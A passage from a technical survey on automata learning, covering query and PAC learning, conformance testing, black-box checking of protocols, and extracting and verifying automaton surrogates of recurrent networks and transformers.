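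Kearns and Valiant use a version of PAC learning that is less likely to accept a bad hypothesis. One oracle draws only words in the language, another draws only words outside it, and the error on each kind is limited separately. In the password example, the first oracle can return only the password, so the learner knows it after one call, and "reject everything" is wrong on 100% of the words in the language. The same classes are learnable in polynomial time under this version and the standard one, but the two accept different hypotheses. Someone who can sample dangerous situations separately can use the same idea for a controller, but it does not help with those that nobody knows how to generate.

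### What membership queries buy

For some classes, Angluin's conversion produces a learner that needs only random examples, because the original learner makes no membership queries. She describes such a learner for k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula requires all of its clauses to hold, and each clause is an "or" of at most k variables or negated variables. The learner starts by requiring every possible clause and never deletes one that the target implies, so each counterexample is an assignment of truth values that the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner then deletes all the clauses that the assignment violates. With n variables there are at most (2n + 1)ᵏ clauses, or 441 for ten variables and k = 2, and each counterexample removes at least one.

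L* still needs its membership queries after the conversion, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method can avoid them. The natural way to learn an automaton from random examples alone is to find the smallest one that fits them, which E Mark Gold proved to be NP-hard in 1978. Li and Vazirani later showed that it remains NP-hard to find one at most 9/8 as large as the smallest. Pitt and Warmuth extended the result to much larger automata. Unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time method can PAC-learn automata of size n by proposing automata of size n^α, for any fixed α.

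All these results assume that the learner must output an automaton. They might not hold for a learner that can output any program, since some other classes become easier to learn when the hypothesis can take a different form. For example, learning an "or" of two conjunctions is NP-hard if the hypothesis must have the same form, but can be done in polynomial time if the hypothesis may be a 2-CNF formula.

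Kearns and Valiant closed this gap, under assumptions that much of modern cryptography relies on. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each ciphertext, paired with its original message, gives her a labelled example of decryption. If she could learn to decrypt efficiently from such examples, she could read other people's messages, so a secure cryptosystem's decryption function must be one that nobody can learn efficiently from examples.

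This example of RSA uses unrealistically small numbers. Alice publishes N = 33 and e = 3. To send the message 5, Bob computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 26. Alice knows that 33 = 3 · 11, so she can work out the secret exponent 7. She then computes the remainder of 26⁷ on division by 33, which is 5, the original message.

Kearns and Valiant ask the learner to predict only the last binary digit of the message, which is 1 for the message 5. Alexi and colleagues had shown that anyone who can predict this digit even slightly better than by guessing can recover the whole message. To keep the target simple, each example also lists the remainders from repeatedly squaring the ciphertext. Here the list begins 26, 16, 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice only has to multiply these three numbers, and the product 10,400 leaves the remainder 5. A polynomial-size Boolean formula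 with the secret key built in can select and multiply the right entries. A reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends the result from formulas to automata.

It follows that if inverting RSA is hard, no polynomial-time learner can use random examples alone to do noticeably better than guessing on all small automata. This holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, and even if all the words have the same length. Kearns and Valiant prove the same result by assuming the hardness of two other problems in number theory, including factoring products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

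L* can learn these same automata in polynomial time from membership queries, even when random examples replace equivalence queries. Kearns and Valiant observe that membership queries therefore provably add power, given the cryptographic assumptions. L* does not threaten RSA, though, because an attacker could not answer its membership queries. She can label ciphertexts she has made herself, but she would need the secret key to label the words L* selects.

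### Where membership queries do not help

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, shows that some classes remain hard to learn even with membership queries, under the same number-theoretic assumptions that Kearns and Valiant used. The argument uses a cryptosystem by Naor and Yung that is designed to stay secure even if an attacker can have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted, which is very close to letting a learner make membership queries. The hard classes include Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits (a simple kind of neural network), two-way automata (which can move back and forth over a word), and unions or intersections of several DFAs.

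L* can learn any intersection of regular languages, because the intersection is also regular. As with the linear classifiers in the previous section, though, the combined DFA can be exponentially larger than the list of small ones. L* is polynomial in the size of the combined DFA, while the hardness result is stated in terms of the size of the list, so the two are consistent. The same gap in size could arise for a controller that has to obey many simple rules at once.

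The password example does not show how PAC learning compares with equivalence queries when the learner may propose any hypothesis. Researchers usually study this setting through the mistake-bound model, in which examples arrive in an arbitrary order and the learner must predict each label before seeing it and keep its total number of mistakes small. A mistake plays the same role as a counterexample, and Nick Littlestone gave methods for converting between mistake-bound learners and equivalence-query learners.

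Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* compares the mistake-bound model with PAC learning for functions of n bits. With unlimited computing power, the same classes are learnable in both models. Any polynomial-time mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner. However, if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some classes have a polynomial-time PAC learner but no polynomial-time mistake-bound learner.

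*Separating PAC and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain (Abstract)* (Blum, 1990) outlines the construction, which is based on a very long sequence of strings in which it is easy to go forwards but hard to go backwards. Once the learner has seen one string, it can predict the labels of all later ones, even those exponentially far ahead. An adversary can present the strings in reverse order, so that the learner never has an earlier string to work from. Random sampling almost never produces this order. After 999 independent draws, the next string comes before all the previous ones with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so a learner that always works from the earliest string seen so far is rarely wrong. PAC learning is easier here because it assumes that nobody chooses the examples to cause trouble, an assumption that is often in doubt in safety work.

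### Three learners on the same machines

These theorems concern worst cases. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compared three learners on 150 benchmark systems from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that build reactive systems from logical specifications. For each benchmark, a synthesis tool built a machine that meets the specification, which the learners then tried to learn.

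L* queried the target machine for its outputs on chosen words, and random walks replaced equivalence queries. RPNI, a passive method, was given 5,000 to 30,000 recorded runs of 20 steps each. Fisman describes RPNI as arranging the positive examples in a tree, then merging states wherever the merged automaton still rejects every negative example. It runs in polynomial time but is not guaranteed to find the smallest automaton.

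The third learner was a state-space model, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps its memory in a vector x. It updates x by the rule x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the encoded input, and computes its output from Cx(t). Gradient descent adjusted the randomly initialised matrices A, B and C on 9,000 recorded runs, with up to 1,000 passes over the data.

For L* and RPNI, the score is the percentage of 1,000 runs generated by the learned machine that the target accepts. For the state-space model, it is the percentage of held-out runs on which every output is correct. The table gives three individual machines and the total:

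| Machine | L* | RPNI | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arbiter | 100% with 888 queries | 100% with 5,000 runs | 100% with 1.8 million presentations |
| Kitchen timer, version 3 | 100% with 11,775 queries | 93.5% with 30,000 runs | 1.1% with 8.1 million presentations |
| Chain, length 10 | No result | 63.0% with 15,000 runs | 94.8% with 8.1 million presentations |
| Machines with a perfect score | 116 of 150 | 84 of 150 | 50 of 150 |

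Fishell and colleagues conclude that state-space models need orders of magnitude more data than the symbolic methods, but this depends on how data is counted. Their figure of 1.8 million presentations for the state-space model comes from 200 passes over the same 9,000 runs. Counting each run once, the model used about as much data as RPNI. RPNI may have needed fewer than 5,000 runs on the easy machines, but they tried no smaller sample. L* uses queries, which are a different unit from runs. The perfect scores are a better basis for comparison, and they still clearly favour L*.

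The reason for the state-space model's poor results is less certain. Fishell and colleagues prove that such a model can exactly reproduce any Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state, and they attribute the failures to gradient descent not finding this structure. But their construction supplies the machine's current state along with each input, while the models in this comparison received only the input, so some of them may have been unable to represent their targets.

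A passive learner such as RPNI depends heavily on what its sample happens to contain. On the kitchen timer, RPNI scored 28.6% with 15,000 runs, fell to 13.9% with 20,000, and reached 93.5% only with 30,000. L* can query the case it is missing. But when L* failed, it often produced nothing, because Fishell and colleagues counted exceeding the time limit as a failure. On seven chain-family machines, with lengths from 10 to 70, L* scored zero, while the state-space model got 93% to 96% of the runs right.

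Exact identification also requires a target with finitely many states. In a second experiment, the target was an arbiter that shares a resource among several clients and must never let any client get more than three grants ahead of the average. This requires unbounded memory, so no finite automaton can represent the target exactly. Fishell and colleagues initialised state-space models with the ordinary arbiter's automaton and trained them, this time with the current state included in the input. These models reached 90% accuracy 243 passes earlier on average than randomly initialised ones.

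L* was not always exact, even when it finished. On a storage benchmark, it used more than a million queries and still scored only 96.3%, averaged over its completed trials. L* cannot halt on a wrong hypothesis if the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly, so the random walks had probably missed a counterexample.

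## Who answers equivalence queries when no perfect teacher exists?

L* stops when the teacher answers yes to an equivalence query, so the learned model is only as reliable as that answer. With a real device or a closed program, the learner can usually only reset the system, send it a word and record the output, which is enough for membership queries. But an equivalence query concerns infinitely many words, so the tester must answer it from finitely many runs and an assumption about the untested words.

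### A test suite with a guarantee

Conformance testing takes a model and a black-box system and looks for a word on which their outputs differ. Its classic form is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) developed before L* existed. Each test joins three pieces:

1. an access word, which takes the hypothesis to one of its states,
2. a middle word, which can be any sequence of up to k + 1 letters,
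3. a distinguishing suffix, from a set that separates every two states of the hypothesis.

The suite contains every combination, and the tester chooses k. If the system passes all the tests and has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the two agree on every word.

To prove this, suppose the hypothesis has n states. The n access words lead to n different states of the system, because the system responds differently to the suffixes after each of them. The system has at most k other states. A shortest route from the first n states to one of the others never repeats a state, so it has at most k letters. Middle words of up to k letters therefore reach every state of the system, and adding one more letter tests every transition. The suffixes match each state reached with exactly one state of the hypothesis, and the tests confirm that every transition leads to the predicted match. The system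 therefore agrees with the hypothesis on words of any length.

The choice of k matters even for the four-state automaton that counts b's. The first hypothesis of L* has one state and accepts nothing. With k = 1, the suite consists of the seven words of up to two letters. The target rejects them all, so the test passes and L* halts with the wrong model. With k = 2, the suite has 15 words, including bbb, which the target accepts. The test finds this error by luck, because the guarantee for k = 2 covers only systems with at most three states. The guarantee covers the four-state target only from k = 3, where the suite has 31 words.

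For a hypothesis with 10 states and 10 inputs, k = 3 gives 10 · 10⁴ = 100,000 combinations of an access word and a four-letter middle word, and the shorter middle words add another 11,110. Distinguishing ten states may take up to nine suffixes, so the suite can reach about a million tests. At ten tests per second, a suite that size would run for about 28 hours, and each increase of k by one multiplies the time by ten. A more efficient suite cannot avoid this growth altogether, because k extra states are enough to hide behaviour that appears only after a password of about k letters.

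### What the tester assumes about faults

No finite test suite can establish that a hypothesis is equivalent to an arbitrary system, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) therefore defines completeness relative to a fault domain, the set of machines that the tester considers possible. A suite is complete if every machine in the fault domain that passes all the tests is equivalent to the hypothesis. The W-method's fault domain contains all machines with at most k more states than the hypothesis.

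That assumption is awkward because someone who treats a system as a black box doesn't know how many states it has. In 2025, Frits Vaandrager and Ivo Melse proposed assuming instead that each state can be reached by some access word followed by at most k further inputs. The proof above used the limit on states only to establish this, so the same suite works under the new assumption. The new assumption also allows far larger systems. With 10 access words, 10 inputs and k = 3, the system may have up to 11,110 states instead of 13. The assumption still fails for a fault that appears only after a long and specific sequence of inputs.

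Many practitioners give up completeness and test at random. Random words support only a statistical claim, like the sampled equivalence queries of PAC learning. RandomWp, a hybrid method, builds tests that reach each state of the hypothesis, take a random walk and then apply a distinguishing suffix. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, found that RandomWp produced fewer wrong models than purely random words for the same number of interactions. The Wp-method, a variant of the W-method with smaller test suites, produced almost none with k = 2 but needed considerably more interactions.

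They also measured how badly a light test can fail. Their benchmark consists of 596 implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, which share 22 underlying models of only 6 to 14 states. With the light test, learning every implementation from scratch took about 2.6 million interactions, or about 4,400 each, and 75.9% of the resulting models were wrong. A more thorough test raised the total to 14.3 million interactions and still left 32.6% of the models wrong. A wrong model may differ from the truth in only one transition, but even one wrong transition can matter in a security protocol.

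In practice there is no true model to compare with. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues suggest learning the same system several times with different random seeds and doubling the number of walks until every run produces the same model. This is a sensible way to choose the number of walks, though runs that agree may all have missed the same rare behaviour.

### Checking a property instead of the whole model

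Someone who learns a model often wants to know only whether the system can violate a particular specification. In 1999, Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which looks for violations while the model is still incomplete. It uses a model checker, a sound and complete verifier for finite models. The method repeats these steps:

1. Learn a hypothesis with membership queries.
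2. Run the model checker on it.
3. If the hypothesis violates the specification, replay the violating word on the real system. If the system misbehaves too, report the bug. If it does not, the word is a counterexample to the hypothesis, so return to step 1 with it.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the specification, run a conformance test. If the test finds a difference, return to step 1 with that word. Otherwise, report that the specification holds.

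The two-state controller from the first section coasts at a first n and brakes at an n directly after another. The specification requires braking at the second of two consecutive n's. An early hypothesis with one state outputs "coast" for every n, so the model checker reports nn as a violation. On replay, the real controller coasts and then brakes, so the violation is not a bug in the controller. The learner can use nn as a counterexample to the hypothesis without having run a conformance test.

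A violation that survives replay is certain even if the hypothesis is wrong elsewhere, because the real system produced it. A verdict of no violations is only as reliable as the conformance test. Suppose the controller has a fault that makes it coast through nn after ten f's in a row. The two-state hypothesis satisfies the specification, and a W-method suite with k = 3 never sends ten f's in a row, so black-box checking would approve the faulty controller.

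Violations that take infinitely long are harder to confirm. If the specification says that the controller must eventually release the brake, a violation is a loop in which it never does, and nobody can replay a loop forever. But if the system has at most N states and goes through the loop N + 1 times, two of the rounds must have started in the same state, so the system can repeat the loop forever. For such specifications, even the verdict "violated" depends on an upper bound on the number of states.

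### Protocols, a card reader and a printer

Network protocols suit these methods because their implementations are easy to reset and their standards define how they should behave. In 2016, Paul Fiterău-Broștean, Ramon Janssen and Frits Vaandrager combined learning with model checking to examine the TCP implementations of Linux, Windows and FreeBSD, and found several violations of the standard. Fiterău-Broștean and a larger team did the same for three SSH servers in 2017. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues, who reuse the SSH models, report that they have 17 to 66 states. All three models satisfied the security properties that the team checked, but the model checker again found violations of the standard. These violations occur in the servers themselves, whereas the security results hold only to the extent that the models are complete.

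Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll learned models of TLS implementations in 2015 and inspected them by eye for transitions that should not have been there. They found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's Secure Socket Extension. In 2014, they had worked with Georg Chalupar and Stefan Peherstorfer on hand-held card readers for internet banking, using a Lego robot to carry out the membership queries by pressing the buttons. The learned model revealed a vulnerability that researchers had earlier found by hand, and the model of an updated reader no longer showed it.

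The best-documented industrial controller is the Engine Status Manager, control software in Océ printers. Wouter Smeenk, Joshua Moerman, Vaandrager and David Jansen learned a model of it in 2015, with 3,410 states and 77 inputs, using about 60 million queries. At one point, none of the existing conformance-testing methods they tried could find a counterexample to a hypothesis that was still wrong. For a model of this size, the W-method with k = 1 requires more than 20 million words even before suffixes are added. They completed the model with a new test method that needed only about three suffixes on average to identify a state. They then built a second model directly from the source code and showed that the two were equivalent. Access to the code thus let them answer the last equivalence query definitively, which is unusual.

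### Saving queries with prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before they start to learn it. Recent algorithms use this knowledge to answer some of the queries without running the system. The table gives the largest or clearest saving from each line of work:

| What the learner can use | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components act independently | Automaton with 494 states | 124 equivalence and 1,013,981 membership queries | 4 equivalence and 380,094 membership queries |
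| Exactly which words lead to errors | Lithography component with 115 states | Only 27 states found after a million symbols | 8,368 symbols |
| 11 of the 22 underlying models | 596 TLS implementations | 14.2 million symbols, 32.9% wrong | 3.5 million symbols, 0.7% wrong |
| Data values already known to matter | Palindromes of up to 12 values | 7.8 million tests | 2.2 million tests |

The first row comes from *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, in which the learner receives rules for rewriting words. If a and b belong to independent components, the rule ba → ab means that their order makes no difference. The rule aa → a means that doing a twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with closing a connection. The learner reuses an earlier answer when a new word rewrites to the same form as one it has already asked about.

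The learner can use the same rules to find errors in a hypothesis. For each rule and each state of the hypothesis, it checks whether both sides of the rule lead from that state to the same state. If they don't, it can construct two words that the rule makes equivalent but the hypothesis classifies differently. The hypothesis must be wrong about one of them, and a single membership query shows which.

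For pairs of independent components, this removed 94% to 98% of equivalence queries on average and 61% to 64% of membership queries. The rule for a single repeatable action removed only about 15% of equivalence queries and 5% of membership queries, and in 16 of 100 cases membership queries rose slightly. These targets were artificial automata that the experimenters already knew. On a real system, the learner would still need a final equivalence query that no rule can answer, and that query takes the most testing.

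Kruger, Junges and Rot exploit the fact that many systems never recover from an error. For example, once a server has closed a connection, it answers every further message with the same error, so a test can stop at the first error. They prove that a complete test suite remains complete after this shortening, provided that errors are permanent. In a toy version of TLS, this reduces the total length of seven tests from 18 letters to 11. If the learner also knows exactly which words cause errors, only one test of two letters remains.

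The lithography result in the table assumes that complete knowledge, which the experimenters extracted from the finished model. They say nobody could realistically obtain it in advance for such a component or for TLS. For TLS, they also went through the published standard by hand and listed only words that must cause errors. This cautious list still saved queries on every model.

An incorrect list can cause the algorithm that relies on it to learn the wrong model. This happened in 55.6% of runs when four transitions in a correct list were altered, and in 87.1% when the list was learned from 10,000 randomly generated runs. The algorithm gave no warning in either case because it never queries a word that the list already rules out. A more careful variant uses the list only as a hint about where to look for new states. It saves little, but an incorrect list cannot cause this kind of error.

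Earlier models of similar systems can also serve as hints. The method of Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues starts with a few words that tell the known models apart. If one model fits the answers, the method runs a conformance test against it. If none fits, or the test fails, it learns a new model and uses the old ones to guess which states to look for. The conformance test is essential, because when half of the TLS models were missing and the experimenters accepted the best match without testing it, 45.9% of the matches were wrong. The 0.7% in the table comes from runs that started with 11 models known to be correct, a better start than most users would have.

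Ordinary automata also cannot represent data such as sequence numbers, which can take too many values for each to be a separate letter. A register automaton can store a value and compare later values with it. If a system reacts differently to a(1)b(1) and a(1)b(2), for example, it must have remembered the 1. The learner has to find such dependencies by trying different combinations of equal and unequal values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the suffix. In *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning*, Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) reuse the dependencies already found, so one combination is often enough to separate two states. On the palindrome benchmark, the share of tests saved grew with the size of the target, from 21% for words of up to four values to 72% for words of up to twelve.

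They also learned models of five servers for DTLS, a relative of TLS. For these, they supplied one known counterexample, a complete handshake, and stopped learning once the model contained it. This allows a fair comparison of speed but doesn't show whether the final models were correct.

### When the answers themselves are unreliable

Everything so far assumes that the same word always produces the same output, but over a network a lost packet may change the output. Suppose that in the counting example the learner asks about a and wrongly receives the answer yes. The words ε and a now appear to lead to different states, so the learner adds a state that does not exist. The proof that L* terminates requires the access words to lead to different states of the target, so a single false answer invalidates it. A learner that stores answers to avoid repeating queries also keeps the false one.

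A learner can reduce wrong answers by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong, independently of each other, and the learner makes 50,000 queries. If it runs each query once, it should expect 500 wrong answers. If it runs each query three times, it should expect about 15, and with seven runs per query the chance of even one wrong answer is below 2%, though this takes seven times as many runs. Long words are more prone to error, since if each message is lost 1% of the time, a word of 20 messages loses at least one in 18% of attempts. Repetition doesn't correct errors with a common cause, such as a server that is slow all afternoon.

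Another approach is to learn a model that includes the variation. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a software library that supports several kinds of model. In an observably nondeterministic automaton, the same input may produce different outputs, but the state, the input and the observed output together determine the next state. Packet loss breaks this condition. If no reply arrives, the observer cannot tell whether the request was lost and the server is still in its old state, or the reply was lost and the server has changed state. Probabilistic automata also give each transition a probability, which the learner can only estimate from how often it has seen that transition. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues consider the existing algorithms for nondeterministic systems inefficient or dependent on restrictive assumptions, and use only deterministic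 models.

A system may also change after someone has learned it, for instance through a firmware update. The old model then loses its guarantee but remains a good first guess. Alex Groce, Peled and Yannakakis developed adaptive model checking, a version of black-box checking that starts from the outdated model and corrects it wherever the real system behaves differently. If the system changes during learning, the answers no longer describe a single machine, and neither a larger k nor more repetitions will produce a correct model.

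## Can an automaton extracted from a neural network be verified in its place?

Like an automaton, a recurrent neural network reads a sequence one letter at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Its memory is a vector h of real numbers. When it reads a letter x, it replaces h with g(h, x), where g is the trained update function. After the last letter, a classifier turns h into "accept" or "reject". The main difference from a DFA is that h can take infinitely many values.

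This similarity suggests an indirect way to verify the network. L* treats the network as the unknown machine, and the network answers each membership query by classifying the word. L* builds a DFA from the answers, and a model checker verifies this DFA, the surrogate, against the specification.

As in black-box checking, a violation found in the surrogate is conclusive once the network repeats it on replay. A proof is harder to transfer. The model checker proves that L(H), the set of words the surrogate accepts, lies inside L(A), the set the specification allows. The network then satisfies the specification if L(R), the set of words it accepts, lies inside L(H). The surrogate may accept more words than the network, so it doesn't have to be exact, but someone still has to establish the inclusion for infinitely many words. Whether the proof transfers therefore depends on how the equivalence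 queries are answered.

### Searching the network's memory for counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied exact learning to a trained recurrent network, for the first time as far as they knew. To answer equivalence queries, they divide the space of memory vectors into finitely many cells and treat the cells as the states of a second automaton. For each cell, they take the first vector that reached it, run the network from that vector on each letter, and record which cell contains the resulting vector.

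Older extraction methods also used cells but fixed them in advance. In 1996, for example, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each memory value into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per value, a network with 50 memory values has 2⁵⁰ cells. Weiss and colleagues start with a single cell and split it only when the network's answers require it.

The method explores the cell automaton and the L* hypothesis side by side, reading the same letters in both. If it reaches a word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently, it returns the word as a counterexample. It may also find two words that lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix separates those states, and the method runs the network on both words with that suffix attached. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either extended word, L* gets a counterexample.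 Otherwise, the network also classifies the two extended words differently, so the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

Suppose a network has been trained on the car-sensor language from the first section, where n must never occur twice in a row, and L* has proposed the correct three-state automaton. At first all memory vectors share one cell, so the empty word and n lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. The suffix n separates these states, so the method runs the network on n and nn. If the network accepts n and rejects nn, it agrees with the hypothesis on both words, and the cell needs splitting. If it accepts nn, it contradicts the hypothesis and, here, also violates the specification.

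The method splits a cell by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest margin it can. Each such split adds only one cell, whatever the size of the memory vector. Because the method starts with so few cells, it could accept a tiny, wrong automaton. To reduce this risk, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected word at the start and make the first split along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 cells.

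The search ends when the cell automaton and the hypothesis agree. Weiss and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that either matches the network, because each cell's behaviour comes from a single vector, and other vectors in the same cell may behave differently. In one of their 54 experiments on small random languages, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In 36 of the 54, it recovered exactly the language used for training. It also recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of languages over 0 and 1 that need at most five states, in under two seconds each.

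### Mistakes in networks with perfect scores

The method is more impressive as a way of finding errors. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise words that have balanced parentheses and may also contain any of the 26 letters. This language is not regular, because the nesting can go arbitrarily deep. Every DFA that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds the surrogates handled a depth of 8 for both networks, compared with only 2 and 3 when random sampling replaced the cell search. Near the end of one run, the cell search also produced an unbalanced word that the network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly.

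Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

The surrogate for this email network was useless, however, because its last complete version had 134 states and classified the training words little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned. They often found that when a network has not generalised properly, the method soon finds several misclassified words, builds a large DFA and runs out of time. The method therefore tends to find violations in networks that generalise poorly, and to produce good surrogates only for networks that are already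 close to a small automaton.

### Letting the specification guide the search

In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine instead answered equivalence queries by testing random words, as in Angluin's PAC conversion. This requires no access to the network's memory. L* may never halt on a language that isn't regular, so they also limited the number of states and the length of the words in membership queries.

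In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) describe that work and compare PAC extraction with their own method, which adapts black-box checking to networks. Once a hypothesis passes the model checker, their method draws random words to look for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

If it finds none, then with confidence 1 − γ such words have a total probability below ε. The hypothesis accepts no forbidden word, so any forbidden word that the network accepts is one of them. The probability of drawing a violation is therefore below ε. This is the inclusion argument from the start of the section with a statistical bound in place of a proof. The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the words.

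Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and trained a network on each. They made 138 specifications by changing some of the DFAs' rejecting states to accepting ones. Each method had ten minutes per case, with ε = γ = 0.0005.

| Method | Average time | Cases with a violation found | Average length of counterexample | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
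| Random sampling alone | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| PAC extraction, then model checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed checking | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Building an accurate surrogate before checking it was a poor use of time, because a rough hypothesis was usually enough to point to a violation. PAC extraction produced automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for property-directed extraction.

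The comparison with random sampling is closer than the average times suggest. The formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues used for sampling alone requires about 16.6 million words before it can report success, far more than can be checked in ten minutes. The 16 cases in which sampling found nothing must therefore have run to the ten-minute limit, and they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds in its average time. About 15,200 words without a violation would have supported the same guarantee, although a sample that small might have missed some of the violations.

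Sampling also found violations in more cases. In at least 13 cases, it must have found a violation that property-directed checking missed. Treating "no violation found" as a proof would have led to the wrong conclusion about those networks.

The surrogate adds an explanation of the network's errors. In one case the network wrongly accepted the word abcee, and in the surrogate the letters abce formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found a repeatable pattern like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. An engineer can learn much more from such a pattern than from a random word of 111 letters.

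Violations and proofs also transfer differently from the automaton to the network when the inputs are numbers. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use register automata as surrogates for networks that classify sequences such as share prices. They check exactly whether a small change to a sequence can change the surrogate's classification. If it can, they try the changed sequence on the network, and if the network's classification also changes, this proves that the network is fragile. If the surrogate passes, the network has only a statistical guarantee, relative to a chosen distribution of inputs.

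### Can any equivalence test be exact?

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a program can check in polynomial time whether two DFAs are equivalent. But the problem can be undecidable when comparing a recurrent network with an automaton.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this for networks that assign each word a weight, as language models do. They compare these networks with automata that assign probabilities. The networks compute with exact fractions and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

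The proof builds on a construction by Hava Siegelmann and colleagues. The digits of one fraction can store an arbitrarily long stack of bits, and two such stacks are enough to simulate any computer program. One unit of the network stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 when it halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output so that the network gives the word of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ as long as the program is running. A one-state automaton that stops with probability 1/2 after each letter assigns exactly the same weights, so the network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the program never halts. An algorithm that always decided equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

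Checking a specification directly is no easier for these networks. Suppose the network accepts a word when the weight it assigns to that word reaches some threshold, and a DFA describes the forbidden words. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no algorithm can always decide whether the network accepts a forbidden word. Comparing the network with the automaton only on words up to a given length is decidable, but still takes exponential time in the worst case.

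If the weights a network assigns to words form a probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether any word's probability differs by more than c between the network and the automaton. It goes through the words until those remaining have a total probability below c in both, so none of them can differ by more than c. This doesn't help with rare words, since the two may disagree completely on every word whose probability is below c.

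Real networks store their numbers in finitely many bits, so they have finitely many memory states and the undecidability proofs no longer apply. But there can still be far too many states to enumerate. A memory of 100 values with 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰. The W-method needs an upper bound on the number of states, and this is the only one available without further analysis. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that it is NP-hard to decide, for words up to a given length, whether the probabilities differ by more than c, even when two bits are enough to store each number in the network.

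An exact comparison may still be possible for a particular network with a convenient structure, but nobody can expect a general-purpose equivalence test that is always right and always finishes in reasonable time.

### A correct-looking surrogate for a faulty transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all positions of a word together instead of carrying a memory from step to step, so methods that search a recurrent memory do not work on them. The work-in-progress paper *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts surrogates from transformers by asking only whether the network accepts a word.

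Tree automata can represent nesting. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for whatever is inside the brackets and the other for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. A version of L* for trees learns which trees the network accepts, using random trees instead of equivalence queries.

An earlier method by Benoît Barbot and colleagues, VPL*, learns bracket languages from recurrent networks in a similar way. It queries the network only on trees of the proper shape, which always spell balanced words, and records "reject" for all other trees without running the network. This saves queries if the network rejects every unbalanced word, but the method never checks whether it does.

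da Silva and Yovine changed the method so that it also queries the network on malformed words, and compared both versions on 18 targets. Fifteen were bracket languages that contain no malformed words. There the two versions behaved identically, and the targets rejected all 24,228 malformed words that came up. On two artificial targets that do accept malformed words, the surrogate grew from 2 states to 12 and from 2 to 21.

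The last target was a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. The original version produced a two-state surrogate after 136 queries, and the grammar derived from it was the textbook grammar of balanced brackets. Once the learner queried malformed words as well, the surrogate grew to 53 states. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 malformed words that the learner tried, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. Each of these acceptances is a definite mistake, but 79% isn't a useful error rate because the learner chose the words.

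A model checker would have proved that the two-state surrogate accepts only balanced words, even though the transformer accepts some unbalanced ones. The PAC test could not have detected this difference, because it compared the surrogate with the recorded answers, which were "reject" for every malformed word regardless of what the transformer would have done. Its statistical guarantee therefore applied to the recorded answers, not to the transformer. The same problem could arise with a controller if a learner queried it only on sensor readings that the controller's designers considered possible.

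### Extracting the memory of a trained agent

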